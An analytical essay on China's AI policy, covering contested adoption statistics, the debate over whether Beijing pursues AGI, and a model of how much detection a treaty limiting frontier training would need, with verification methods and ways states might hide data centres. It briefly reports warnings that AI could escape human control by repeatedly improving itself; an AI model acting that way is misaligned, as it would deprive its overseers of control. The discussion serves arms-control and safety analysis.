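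Pan Helin, an economist on one of MIIT's expert committees, took the argument further in an interview with National Business Daily. He said China should start with manufacturing, connected cars and public services, and should not get absorbed in pure theory or a race over model size. These were his own views, whereas the ministers at the meeting also asked for work on key technologies and algorithms and did not criticise anyone for building large models.

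On the day of the meeting, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, covering large models, agents and computing clusters, to China's list of export-restricted technologies. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线* reports that the draft exempts anything already published, for example as open source. A commerce ministry spokesman warned that attackers could use the 23 technologies against critical infrastructure and defence systems, which suggests that officials see AI as a potential weapon as well as a source of economic growth.

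The other was about jobs. On 23 October the State Council's General Office issued opinions on adapting employment policy to AI, and in November the NDRC promised closer monitoring of job losses, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国家发改委：密切关注AI对就业影响*. Officials hope AI will create occupations such as model trainer and data labeller. If unemployment rose, leaders might slow the AI adoption they now promote.

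### What the adoption figures count

By December 2026 Chinese officials were quoting AI adoption rates from about 10% to more than 80%. The range is this wide partly because each body counts something different.

| Body | Figure | What it counts | What is unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NDRC, July and December 2026 | Over 80% | "Overall penetration" of AI in key industries | Which industries, and whether it counts firms, output or tasks |
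| MIIT, July and December 2026 | Over 30% | Larger manufacturers that use AI technology | How much use is enough |
| State research centre, first half of 2026 | 34.2% | Use of AI in key manufacturing scenarios | Which scenarios, and how it combines them |
| Same centre | 10.6% | Larger manufacturers that use large models | Whether a trial counts |

"Larger" means above the official size threshold, which for industrial firms is 20 million yuan (about $3 million) in annual revenue. MIIT's figure excludes the millions of small workshops below that threshold, which probably use less AI.

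The NDRC has not published a definition of its 80% figure, so outsiders can only guess how it relates to MIIT's 30%. The NDRC may weight firms by size. Suppose an industry has ten large firms that make 75% of its output and 90 small ones that make the rest. All the large firms use AI, and so do 18 of the small ones. Counted by firms, adoption is 28%. Counted by output, it is 75% plus a fifth of the remaining 25%, or 80%. The NDRC may also have chosen industries, such as finance or telecommunications, that use far more AI than manufacturing does. In either case, the 80% would not be the share of Chinese companies using AI.

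Officials and state media also repeated the same figures months apart. Wang gave the figure of 80% in July, and Xinhua repeated it in December. Yicai reported MIIT's "over 30%" in July, and a ministry official used it again in December. Adoption may have stalled, but it seems more likely that officials wait for a round number before updating. Figures that begin with "over" are nearly useless for measuring how fast adoption is growing.

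The research centre's figures are better for this purpose. *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%* (Ma and Wang, 2026) cites the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which works for MIIT, as reporting that the rate for key manufacturing scenarios was 34.2%, 5.5 points higher than the year before. At that pace, reaching 70% would take about six and a half years. If the comparison is with the end of 2025, the gain took only six months and reaching 70% would take a little over three years. The State Council's target for 2027 covers devices and agents, so the Council may claim success while most of the important jobs in Chinese factories are still done without AI.

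If about 30% of larger manufacturers use AI and 10.6% use large models, roughly two-thirds of the users rely entirely on other kinds of AI, such as cameras that look for scratches. This is approximate because the two figures come from different counts. When Wang described what China's advanced smart factories do with AI, she named quality inspection, production monitoring and fault diagnosis, much of which was possible before ChatGPT. A limit on frontier training would barely affect these uses, which supports the view that Beijing could accept a limit with little economic loss. But the growth that planners expect from agents and large models has mostly not happened yet, and those uses might benefit more from better models.

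Independent surveys that could test these percentages are hard to find. Almost all the published figures come from the agencies that promote AI, or from bodies that answer to them. The statistics bureau is at least separate from those agencies, and its local teams have begun to survey firms and hospitals directly.

In Qingdao, a coastal city in Shandong, one team surveyed several medical institutions and 160 residents. Half the institutions had adopted AI products, and all of those had a system to help with diagnosis. Of the residents, 47.6% had used AI for health care, mostly to ask for advice. The team's report also includes some implausibly good local claims, such as that doctors in one district agree with their diagnostic software 99.95% of the time. A more believable figure comes from a centre that reads scans for 30 public hospitals, where doctors' reading time fell from 30–50 minutes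 to 5–8 minutes.

### The 1.2 trillion yuan industry

Officials can more easily show success in the size of the AI industry, where they have beaten a target. The core industry has passed 1.2 trillion yuan (about $180 billion) and has more than 6,600 companies, according to a CCTV report that Global Times cited in December 2026. The statistics bureau's newspaper had given 1.2 trillion yuan as the 2025 figure and expected 1.7 trillion for 2026, so the figure cited in December was probably a year old.

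In 2017 the State Council set targets for the core AI industry of more than 400 billion yuan by 2025 and one trillion by 2030. If the reported figures are right, the industry reached three times the 2025 target on time and passed the 2030 target five years early.

It is doubtful that this is the same industry. The 2017 plan separated the core industry from "related" industries, which were supposed to exceed five trillion yuan by 2025. Wang told reporters in July 2026 that China's AI-*related* industry had exceeded one trillion yuan in 2025. If she meant what the 2017 plan meant by "related", China missed that target by about four-fifths. More likely, she meant roughly what others call the core industry, and the two terms are no longer clearly separated. The growth rates do not match either, since she predicted more than 30% in 2026 and going from 1.2 to 1.7 trillion yuan requires about 42%.

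Figures from Hefei give some idea of what the national total might include. At the end of 2025 the city's main AI park, China Speech Valley, had 2,400 companies with revenue of 239.6 billion yuan. On those figures the park would account for a fifth of the national core industry's revenue and over a third of its companies, which is too much even for a city as important in Chinese AI as Hefei. Local officials probably count all the revenue of every firm in the park, including firms that make ordinary electronics, and the national statisticians may or may not do the same. Nobody has published a definition that would make the totals for 2017 and 2025 comparable.

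Even the full 1.2 trillion yuan is less than 1% of China's GDP of about 140 trillion yuan. This comparison overstates the industry's share, because GDP counts only the value that firms add, while the industry figure appears to count sales.

### Evidence on productivity

China's leaders made total factor productivity the core indicator in October 2026, so the most relevant evidence would show whether AI has raised it. There is very little such evidence, and most of it comes from factories that officials picked as examples.

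MIIT reports the most impressive figures. At 15 "leading" smart factories, efficiency rose by 29% on average and the share of defective products fell by 47%, according to World Journal's *AI領航… 中國累計建4.3萬智能工廠 樹立轉型標竿*. The ministry chose these factories as the best of the more than 43,000 officially recognised smart factories China had at the time, or about one in 2,900. They had installed sensors, robots and new software along with AI, and nobody has separated the effect of AI from the rest. People's Daily Online describes an asphalt plant in Shandong where an AI model now adjusts the controls. Manual operations in the control room fell by more than 80%, but the company did not publish what it spent or saved.

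The Hefei survey is more useful because it covers 200 large, medium and small manufacturers. Of these, 44.0% had reduced costs with AI, by an average of 7.1%. About a tenth of that group had saved more than 20%. If the other 56% saved nothing, the average saving across all 200 would be about 3.1%. With a random sample of that size, the 44% would have a margin of error of about seven points.

That is a respectable gain if it is real, but I would not assume the whole country could match it. Hefei has had years of AI subsidies and iFlytek is based there, so its factories should be ahead of most. The firms reported their own savings, and they may have left out what the AI systems cost or what the government paid towards them. The 7% is also worth far less if it applies only to inspection than if it applies to all costs, including materials. Without a group of similar factories that did not adopt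 AI, we can't tell how much these firms would have saved anyway.

Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's Development Research Center, gave a more cautious account to China Daily in November. He thinks the main obstacles to using AI widely in manufacturing are strict requirements for data and reliability, the great variety of production lines, and cost, rather than the quality of large models. This fits Ding's argument. If Yang is right, a stronger model from a secret training run would not do much for Chinese factories in the next few years.

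He also said that AI's short-term contribution to growth would depend on investment in computing infrastructure. In growth accounting, a new data centre counts as capital. It raises output while it and its chips are being built, but it raises total factor productivity only later, if firms use it well. A planner who needs growth next year therefore has a reason to build computing centres whether or not factories are ready for them, a practice the October guidelines warn against.

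This construction also matters for a limit on training. At the end of June 2026, by MIIT's count, China had 2.185 × 10²¹ operations per second of AI computing capacity and 52 sites with at least 10,000 AI chips each. One per cent of that capacity could reach a training limit of 10²⁶ operations in about 53 days. The actual time would be longer, because the official total probably counts chips at low precision and includes many that are too scattered to work on one model. But a cluster of 10,000 chips could reach the limit in about four months, and each of the 52 sites already has at least that many.

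## The dispute over whether Beijing is also pursuing AGI

China has individual sites with enough chips for a large training run, but analysts disagree about whether its government wants to use them to build AGI. Since 2025, some have argued that China is not racing towards AGI, and others that AGI has become central to its strategy. Both groups quote many of the same documents.

Part of the disagreement is over what "pursuing" and "racing" mean. "Pursuing" AGI implies only funding research on it. "Racing" usually also implies expecting AGI soon and believing that the first country to build it will gain a decisive advantage. A government can fund the research without expecting AGI soon, and can expect AGI soon without believing in a decisive advantage, so proof that Beijing funds AGI research does not show that it is racing. Whether Beijing believes in a decisive advantage matters most for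 arms control, but there is less evidence about this, either way, than about its funding or its timelines.

### The case that China is not racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China's leaders had never made AGI a national target and might not even want it in the form Americans describe. They found no sign of a "Manhattan-type" project, a crash programme like the one that built the American atomic bomb. When Chinese companies released models that matched leading Western ones in 2024, the government responded by promoting adoption harder. They say the race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

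They also report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is close and see today's methods as a promising but probably inadequate step towards it. This evidence is ambiguous, because an adviser who thinks large language models are not enough might want less spending on AGI, or more spending on other ways of building it. Some prominent figures reject the goal. Qian (2026) reports in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI development strategy, thinks getting AI to everyone matters more to China than AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, has a similar view, though he also has a commercial reason to hold it, since Huawei sells hardware to factories.

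Rinehart (2025), of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues in *China's AI Strategy* that Beijing puts adoption ahead of AGI. He cites Xi's April 2025 readout and the 2024 meeting of the National People's Congress, where most delegates treated AGI as a distant goal, though some had called for an AGI moonshot a year earlier. Rinehart quotes three long passages from the readout, on industry, international cooperation and policy support, but omits the paragraph in which Xi said that getting ahead requires breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools.

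Rinehart also repeats a good question from Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University. If Xi believed what American laboratories say about AI, wouldn't he find even a small American lead "nearly intolerable"? Rinehart answers that Chinese policymakers are pursuing a different goal. But Xi may find the lead hard to tolerate and see no quick remedy except building up China's own chip industry, which he has ordered officials to do.

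Public money has mostly gone to things other than AGI. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) for AI over five years, and its chairman linked large models to national security. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate points out that this is $28 billion a year for the whole field, including robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials, and that state banks avoid speculative research. The believer answers that the chairman named computing centres in the eight national data-centre hubs as a priority. Those centres could be used for AGI or for other AI work.

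Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) makes the most detailed case about companies. It argues that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, on adoption and on putting AI into physical products such as cars, phones and robots. They release most of their leading models for free download and sell services around them. Brookings names two exceptions, company heads who do talk about AGI: Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming) of Alibaba. These exceptions are significant because both companies are among the most important AI companies in China.

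### The case that China is pursuing AGI too

Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, argues that Beijing wants both frontier models and wide adoption, so officials who praise AI in factories are describing half of the strategy. In his account, adoption brings growth and public support, and frontier research gives China a general intelligence that no foreign government can withhold. The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are supposed to apply breakthroughs on a large scale.

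Johnson often infers the state's beliefs from company statements. He quotes Wu as saying that AGI is a certainty and that the final goal is artificial superintelligence, and concludes that the Party-state sees general intelligence as attainable and necessary. But Wu was speaking for a company that sells computing power, and he may have been going further than the government's position or just advertising.

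CSET's claim, that China has not reduced its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI, is narrower and easier to defend. CSET was responding to articles in which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the retired general Jack Shanahan praised China for applying AI widely while America chased AGI. CSET agrees with them that American companies depend too much on large language models, but not that China has turned away from AGI. Besides large models, China funds brain-inspired AI, systems that connect computers to brains, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world through a robot or another machine.

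Several leading Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the most likely route to an early form of AGI, because acting in the physical world provides endless data and feedback on mistakes. If they are right, a warehouse robot is both a practical application and an experiment in general intelligence. But officials can fund such robots without sharing this view. Qian thinks the state probably supports embodied AI because the birth rate is low and the workforce is shrinking.

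### What the Chinese texts contain

Many of the arguments depend on the term 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The table sets Johnson's readings beside the Chinese wording. The last document in the table came out after his article.

| Text | Chinese wording | Jamestown's reading | Is the disputed term there? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State Council AI plan, 2017 | 通用人工智能数学模型 | General intelligence is a core research target | Once, in an ambiguous phrase |
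| Beijing city measures, 2023 | 探索通用人工智能新路径 | The city treats AGI as achievable | Yes, and in the title |
| Xi's study session, April 2025 | 占领先机、赢得优势 | Tacit endorsement of AGI | No |
| Industry ministry meeting, June 2025 | 通用大模型 | AGI is part of national industrial strategy | No, the phrase means "general large models" |
| AI Plus opinions, August 2025 | 智能体 (agents) | "Applied AGI" is a national benchmark | No |
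| Five-year plan, March 2026 | 探索通用人工智能发展路径 | | Yes |

Johnson's case is strongest for the city of Beijing and weakest for the national documents of 2025. He also cites the 2017 plan's call for AI with strong "generalization" (泛化) as evidence of an interest in general intelligence. In machine learning, the word means that a system works on examples it didn't see in training, which is required even of a system that only detects scratches.

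Johnson's reading of AI Plus has a similar problem. He writes that the State Council wanted companies whose operating logic is rooted in general intelligence, but the Chinese text describes them as based on 人工智能 (artificial intelligence). Johnson added the word "general." The State Council's opinions do support research on several technical paths and very large computing clusters, and he could have used those passages to make a more careful case that Beijing is pursuing AGI.

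The five-year plan is better evidence for his side. In Xinhua's Chinese text, planners encourage work on agents, embodied AI and other methods, and on exploring development paths for 通用人工智能. In the next sentence, they call for general large models (通用大模型) and specialised industry models to be developed together. Qian infers from the use of two terms that the first now means AGI. In a 2026 DigiChina forum on the plan, Johanna Costigan translates the first term as "general-purpose AI", while Paul Triolo reads it as AGI.

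Qian has the better argument. Versatile chatbots were common in China by 2026, so planners had no need to look for a path to them. But official writers use the term loosely. CCID (2025), a research institute under the industry ministry, begins a report on the "general AI" industry with the size of the market for large language models. In April 2023 a Chinese brokerage defined the term as machines that think like people, then recommended smart home appliances to investors as a way to benefit from it. The philosopher Liu Yongmou finds no consistent definition even among technical writers.

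Even if the planners meant AGI, they gave it very little space. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* counts less than half a sentence about it in 140 pages. The plan is much firmer on applications, where officials are to seize the "commanding heights" (制高点), but planners only asked officials to assess the case for (论证) building very large computing clusters. Costigan adds that Premier Li left AGI out of that month's work report, which suggests a long-term interest rather than a task for the year.

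### Institutes and provinces

The clearest case of state support for human-like AI is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which Zhu Songchun founded in 2020 with backing from the city and two ministries. According to the institute's 2026 brochure, Zhu started special classes in general AI at Peking and Tsinghua universities in 2021, and the institute opened a national key laboratory with Peking University in 2023. In 2024 the institute presented Tong Tong, a simulated little girl that it calls the world's first general intelligent agent. The city government mentioned the agent in its annual work report.

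In its 2023 measures, the city also planned infrastructure for such research, including shared computing power and data, platforms for testing general AI, and operating systems and compilers for large models. It wanted researchers to explore brain-inspired and embodied systems. In a related plan, the Beijing Municipal Government aimed to make the city a globally influential AI innovation hub by 2025.

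Other places adopted the term with less of the substance. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a general AI competition in Ulanqab, a data-centre city, with more than 120 companies, and Anhui co-hosted one in Wuhu with more than 300 teams. Both contests were for AI applications, and the best projects in Anhui's could win provincial subsidies if they moved to the province. This looks like ordinary competition for investment, using a term the Politburo had used that April. Shanghai's 2025 programme is closer to research, because it lists embodied, scientific, spatial, swarm and brain-inspired intelligence as separate fields. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre for AGI software in 2024.

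Chongqing's plans show that the two aims can appear together. In July 2026 the city government set 2030 targets of more than 250 billion yuan for core AI industries and over 90% penetration of smart devices and agents. The second target comes from AI Plus. The city's planning commission had also drafted an AI Plus plan with a short section on the "endogenous evolution" of agents (智能体内生进化), which apparently means agents that improve themselves. The draft also has many pages on tourism, health care and factories, so an outsider could misjudge it by reading only the title or looking only for signs of AGI.

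### What the laboratories are building

Several laboratory leaders have said that they want AGI. Liang of DeepSeek calls it his company's destination and says the laboratory is betting on three paths to it: mathematics and code, natural language, and models that handle several kinds of input. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. In early 2025 Wu named AGI as Alibaba's ultimate goal, noting that half of the world's GDP is wages. By that September, his goal was superintelligence. Robin Li of Baidu, by contrast, thinks today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to get there.

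These statements also serve as advertising. Zhang Peng, the head of Z.ai, described his route to AGI in an interview shortly before the company went public. He wants to build a "brain" that understands the world, give it hands and feet, and feed the results of its actions back into training so that it keeps improving. Qian finds versions of this loop among company founders, academics and state-backed scientists, so it is less likely to be pure marketing. State-led funds invested in Zhipu, as Z.ai was then known, in March 2025, so some public money does reach a company that says it wants AGI.

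The two professors who have lectured the Politburo on AI, Gao Wen in 2018 and Zheng in 2025, both have broad ambitions for it. Gao wrote in *People's Daily* in February 2025 that AI was in transition from "weak" to "strong". In *Embodied Intelligence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) start from the aim of making machines think and act like people, and call embodied AI one of the key paths to that goal. However, the global race they want China to lead is in embodied AI.

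That path looks slow because a laboratory can't copy an improved robot in minutes, as it can an improved program. China's more than 140 makers of humanoid robots released over 330 products in 2025, according to industry ministry figures in Wang and Zhang (2026). The main difficulty Wang and Zhang report is getting robots to behave consistently from one unit to the next. One founder described robots that moved abnormally because workers had spread the glue unevenly when assembling the motors.

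American laboratories mostly hope for a faster loop, in which AI writes code and runs experiments to build its own successor. Qian argues that Chinese laboratories are doing much the same work without announcing it. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute claimed that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and presented the work as a contribution to AI Plus. In February 2026 MiniMax, which other Chinese companies see as purely commercial, claimed that AI was writing 80% of its new code.

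In June 2024 Zhang Yaqin, who leads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, was already describing agents that write code, use tools and upgrade themselves. Laboratories would automate programming whatever they think of AGI, because it saves money. The absence of self-improvement from Chinese documents is therefore not reliable evidence that nobody is attempting it.

### Chips, spending and the performance gap

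Chinese laboratories have much less to spend. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026 by the time Brookings wrote, and they have raised their plans since. In early 2025, Alibaba planned to spend $52.4 billion over three years, a record for a private Chinese company. That is $17.5 billion a year, about a ninth of the average for the four American companies. The comparison leaves out other large Chinese companies, such as ByteDance and Tencent, but it would take many of them to close the gap.

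China's shortage of AI chips is partly a problem of how they are distributed. ChinaTalk's sceptic cites an estimate that China added over a million AI chips in 2024. If each sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second, a tenth of them working together could reach a training limit of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. But many of the chips are probably slower than that, and they are scattered across small, often underused data centres. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, in the DigiChina forum, partly blames state companies and agencies that run their own machines. Only about 28% of Chinese computing uses the cloud, compared with about 60% in the United States, so small centres compete with the big cloud companies for the same chips.

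Chinese developers respond by getting more out of each chip. Storing a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory they take up, and Moonshot has trained a model to run in only 4 bits. DeepSeek's V3.2 uses sparse attention, so it compares each word with only some of the earlier words. Brookings judged that V3.2 nearly matched GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on complex reasoning, probably with far less compute. American companies have released much stronger models since, so that comparison no longer reflects the current gap.

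Chinese models may be close behind the leading ones partly because of distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reported it, although Brookings thinks it explains only part of the Chinese results. A laboratory that relies on distillation can stay close behind cheaply but will find it hard to overtake its rival, so a narrow gap does not show that China could soon lead.

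### Three explanations for the emphasis on diffusion

Chinese leaders may sincerely believe that adoption matters most. They may emphasise it because China is short of chips. Or they may talk about AI in hospitals and factories to reassure foreigners while preparing to pursue AGI. These explanations fit today's documents about equally well, but they predict different behaviour if conditions change.

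| Explanation | If chips become plentiful | If AI begins to speed up AI research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sincere belief | Most new chips run existing models for companies and public services | A slow response, because officials look first for gains in factories |
| Adaptation to scarcity | Companies and the state gather chips into very large training clusters, and official texts give the frontier more room | A crash effort to obtain chips, or a sudden interest in limiting American training |
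| Messages for foreigners | Large training clusters appear, but the public language stays the same | Reassuring speeches continue while budgets and secrecy grow |

A shortage of chips explains the laboratories' behavior well, but it does not explain the origin of the government's language, since the State Council called AI a new engine of growth in 2017, five years before the main American controls on AI chips. It also fits badly with Beijing's response when the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip. According to Brookings, Beijing limited imports of the chip to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government that expected AGI within two or three years would probably have bought as many as it could, whereas one that expected a contest lasting decades might accept weaker models now in return for an independent supply of chips later.

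A chip shortage could also produce sincere belief. Qian suggests that researchers who can't get enough chips have a reason to favour theories of AGI in which chips are not decisive and China's factories and robots are an advantage. A belief formed this way might weaken once chips became plentiful, surprising even observers who had correctly judged it sincere.

The theory about foreign audiences has some support. In early 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science and technology commission, said that China would not join in "unrestrained international competition" over AI. ChinaTalk's believer dismisses this as diplomatic rhetoric. But most of the growth language is in instructions to Chinese officials, who act on it. If the leaders privately wanted a national AGI project, telling every province to spend its AI money on applications would be an expensive way to hide it.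 The five-year plan also mentions AGI, which a government trying to reassure foreigners would have left out. The theory better explains omissions, such as the disappearance of the army from civilian AI plans.

So sincere belief best explains what the national leadership tells its officials, while scarcity explains more of what companies do. Beijing's advisers do know about the alternative. In a foreword from January 2026, CAICT, another state research institute, wrote that AI was moving from being capable to being useful. The same foreword described models that improve by themselves through contact with the real world, and a contest over gigawatt-scale computing centres.

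Recent events may already bear on the second column of predictions. Qian wrote in 2026 that, by most accounts, leading American laboratories had begun to automate their own coding. Chinese leaders kept pushing applications in their October guidelines, as we would expect if their stated view is sincere. But the ministries' proposal that month to restrict exports of 23 AI technologies suggests growing concern about the most capable systems. A few months is too short to tell whether Chinese leaders have a settled belief or are just slow to react. Beijing's limits on importing the H200 may give an earlier sign, because a government afraid of falling behind would have little reason to keep them and could lift them without admitting any change of strategy.

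## Whether a growth-centred view of AI lowers the demand for verification

If secret American training would do little harm to a growth-centred China, China could accept a higher chance of missing it. But a government that thinks frontier training matters less also has less reason to limit it, which can bring the probability of detection it requires back up.

### When an agreement is worth joining

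Consider a state deciding whether to join a limit on frontier training. Let G be its gain from mutual restraint, such as a lower risk of accidents or less money spent on racing. Let C be the cost of admitting inspectors, including the secrets they might learn. The state also runs the risk that its rival cheats unnoticed. If p is the chance that the rival cheats, d the detection probability and L the loss from undetected cheating, that risk costs p(1 − d)L on average. The state should join if

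G − C ≥ p(1 − d)L,

which makes its required detection probability

d = 1 − (G − C)/(pL).

As a hypothetical example in arbitrary units, let G = 10, C = 2 and p = 0.4. A state that thinks a secret model could decide its contest with its rival might set L at 200. Without checks, it would expect to lose 0.4 × 200 = 80 from cheating, against a net gain of 8 from the agreement. It would join only if checks removed nine-tenths of that loss, so it needs d = 0.90. A growth-centred state might set L at 25. It would expect to lose only 10 without checks, so d = 0.20 would be enough. If it set L at 20 or lower, it would join without verification.

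The growth-centred state could also tolerate slow detection. In the formula, a violation does no harm if inspectors discover it. Suppose instead that even a discovered violation causes a loss of a fifth of L, because the violator has already copied the model. The state with L at 200 would then refuse the agreement even if inspectors caught every violation, since it would still expect to lose 0.4 × 40 = 16. The growth-centred state would only need d to rise from 0.20 to 0.25.

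Chinese leaders could think a race to AGI is foolish and still expect Americans to cheat to win it. Paul Triolo thinks they increasingly suspect the United States of racing. If Chinese leaders put p at 0.8 instead of 0.4, the growth-centred state would need d = 0.60.

### Less fear also means less to gain

The comparison so far gives both states the same G, which is probably wrong. One of the main reasons to limit frontier training is to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and a state that doesn't expect frontier training to produce such an advantage gains less from a limit. If the growth-centred state has G = 3, its net gain is 1, and it needs d = 1 − 1/10 = 0.90, the same as the state that fears the frontier.

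| State's view | G | L | Net gain (G − C) | Expected loss without checks (pL) | Required d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A secret model could be decisive | 10 | 200 | 8 | 80 | 0.90 |
| Growth-centred, still values restraint | 10 | 25 | 8 | 10 | 0.20 |
| The same, but expects the rival to cheat (p = 0.8) | 10 | 25 | 8 | 20 | 0.60 |
| Growth-centred, gains little from restraint | 3 | 25 | 1 | 10 | 0.90 |
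| Growth-centred, gains almost nothing | 2 or less | 25 | 0 or less | 10 | Not worth joining |

The required detection probability is 0.90 in both cases because the net gain and L both fell to an eighth of their original size. A growth-centred view lowers the required probability only if it shrinks the net gain by a smaller proportion than it shrinks L. The fixed cost of inspections makes this harder. If G were always a twentieth of L, a state with L = 100 would need d = 0.925, slightly more than a state with L = 200, and at L = 40 the net gain would be zero.

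So the inference works only if Beijing has some other reason to want restraint, such as fear of accidents. An American model that escaped its developers' control, or helped criminals attack Chinese banks, would harm China even if nobody won the race. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported in its *Special Edition* that Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo in April 2025, warned three months later that AI could escape control by repeatedly improving itself. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the Chinese AI scientist Yi Zeng as saying that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. MIRI, an American institute, favours an international halt to superintelligence research, so it had reason to collect such statements. In another issue, AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had acknowledged the risk of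 losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority, because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

But fear of accidents also raises L, because a secret training run could cause one. If the growth-centred state had G = 10 and its L rose from 25 to 60, it would need d = 0.67.

Washington could also offer relief from chip controls in return for Chinese participation. If China valued that relief at 5, a growth-centred state with G = 3 would have a net gain of 6 and need only d = 0.40. But the extra chips would make Chinese cheating more dangerous to the United States, which might then ask for stricter checks in China.

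### The rival's temptation to cheat

Checks also have to deter cheating, and whether they do depends on the potential cheat's beliefs rather than China's. Suppose a rival gains g from cheating unseen and loses s if inspectors catch it. Its expected gain from cheating is (1 − d)g − ds, so checks deter it only if

d ≥ g/(g + s).

If g = 20 and s = 5, deterrence requires d = 0.80. A growth-centred China would be satisfied with d = 0.20, but at that level the rival could expect to gain 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 5 = 15 by cheating. With that incentive to cheat, Beijing could hardly keep assuming a 40% chance of cheating. If it treated cheating as certain, it would need d = 0.68 even with L at 25. That figure is, if anything, too low, because the formula still includes China's full gain from a restraint that the United States would not be practising.

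Heavier penalties would help, since with s = 20 deterrence requires only d = 0.50. But to deter a rival at d = 0.20, s would have to be 80, four times what the rival hopes to gain. In a 2024 statement published in Noema as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Western and Chinese scientists suggested making market access conditional on compliance. The United States and China already restrict much of their trade in advanced technology, however, so they have less trade left to threaten to cut off.

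Both countries also have to sign the agreement. If Washington puts L at 200, it will ask for something like 0.90, and because rivals usually get the same inspection rights, that request would apply to Chinese data centres too. A China that worried little about missed violations would have to decide whether to admit inspectors it thought unnecessary. Its tolerance would loosen inspections in America only if Washington also wanted them looser.

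### What detection probability is within reach

Researchers have begun to work out how states could check a limit on training. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts the methods by how much cooperation they need. Satellites and spies need almost none, inspectors need access, and other methods depend on the chips. In this section, "light" checks are mostly the methods that need little access.

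Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not gone through formal peer review, describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three of them rely on people:

- programmes that let staff report violations safely
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Two layers use devices attached to the chips. Network taps copy the data passing between chips so inspectors can compare it with what the laboratory declared. Sensors measure things such as power use to check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. The sixth layer uses security features inside the chips to record what the chips did.

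Baker and colleagues think the three staff-based layers could offer some assurance with little preparation. Cheats could probably get around the other three until engineers solve several problems, such as how to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design.

Suppose each layer has a 30% chance of exposing a violation, independently of the others. The three staff-based layers would together catch 1 − 0.7³, or about 66% of violations, and all six would catch about 88%. By the earlier numbers, today's methods would satisfy a relaxed China but would not deter a rival with a lot to gain. Even all six would fall just short of what a state that feared the frontier would want. The real figure for the staff-based layers is probably lower, because they are not fully independent. For example, confining a secret project to a few hundred loyal people would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

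In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe hidden data centres as the hardest problem. They measure sites in units of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. A site with 10,000 of these draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. One researcher's software for spotting data centres in satellite images found every test site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. A site with 1,000 chips uses cooling equipment much like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive equipment outside.

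Those estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to hide. Their 10,000-chip figure rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

How much this matters depends on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals that would prohibit training runs above thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If each chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second, as in the earlier examples, a site would reach the limit in the following times.

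| Limit (operations) | 100 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ | 116 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 32 years | 116 days | 12 days |
| 10²⁷ | 317 years | 3 years | 116 days |

States that want light checks can get them by setting a high limit on training. Breaking the highest limit quickly would take close to 100,000 chips, and satellites and spies have a fair chance of finding a site that large. The hardware for a run that breaks the lowest limit could fit in a shipping container. The 1963 test ban is a precedent for choosing a limit that is easier to verify. Its parties left out underground tests, so they could rely on their own intelligence instead of intrusive inspections (Johnson 1996). A high limit on AI training would probably constrain American laboratories more than Chinese ones, which have far fewer chips, and Washington might refuse it for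 that reason.

Even a high limit would get harder to check. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and chips' computing power per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, the same computing power would need only about 12 megawatts after five years, close to the size at which satellites begin to miss sites. Scher and Thiergart also note that some naval reactors generate enough power to run a large site off the grid. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether data centres could be hidden at sea, but it is still unclear whether anyone could build one there big enough to train a frontier model.

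Without inspectors, China might learn more about American sites than the United States could about Chinese ones. Much public tracking of data centres relies on building permits and company documents, which are probably easier to get in the United States. The largest American data centres are not secret, but a satellite image of one does not show what its chips are doing. To learn that, Beijing would need leaks, spies or access.

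### Being behind, the cost of inspections and changing beliefs

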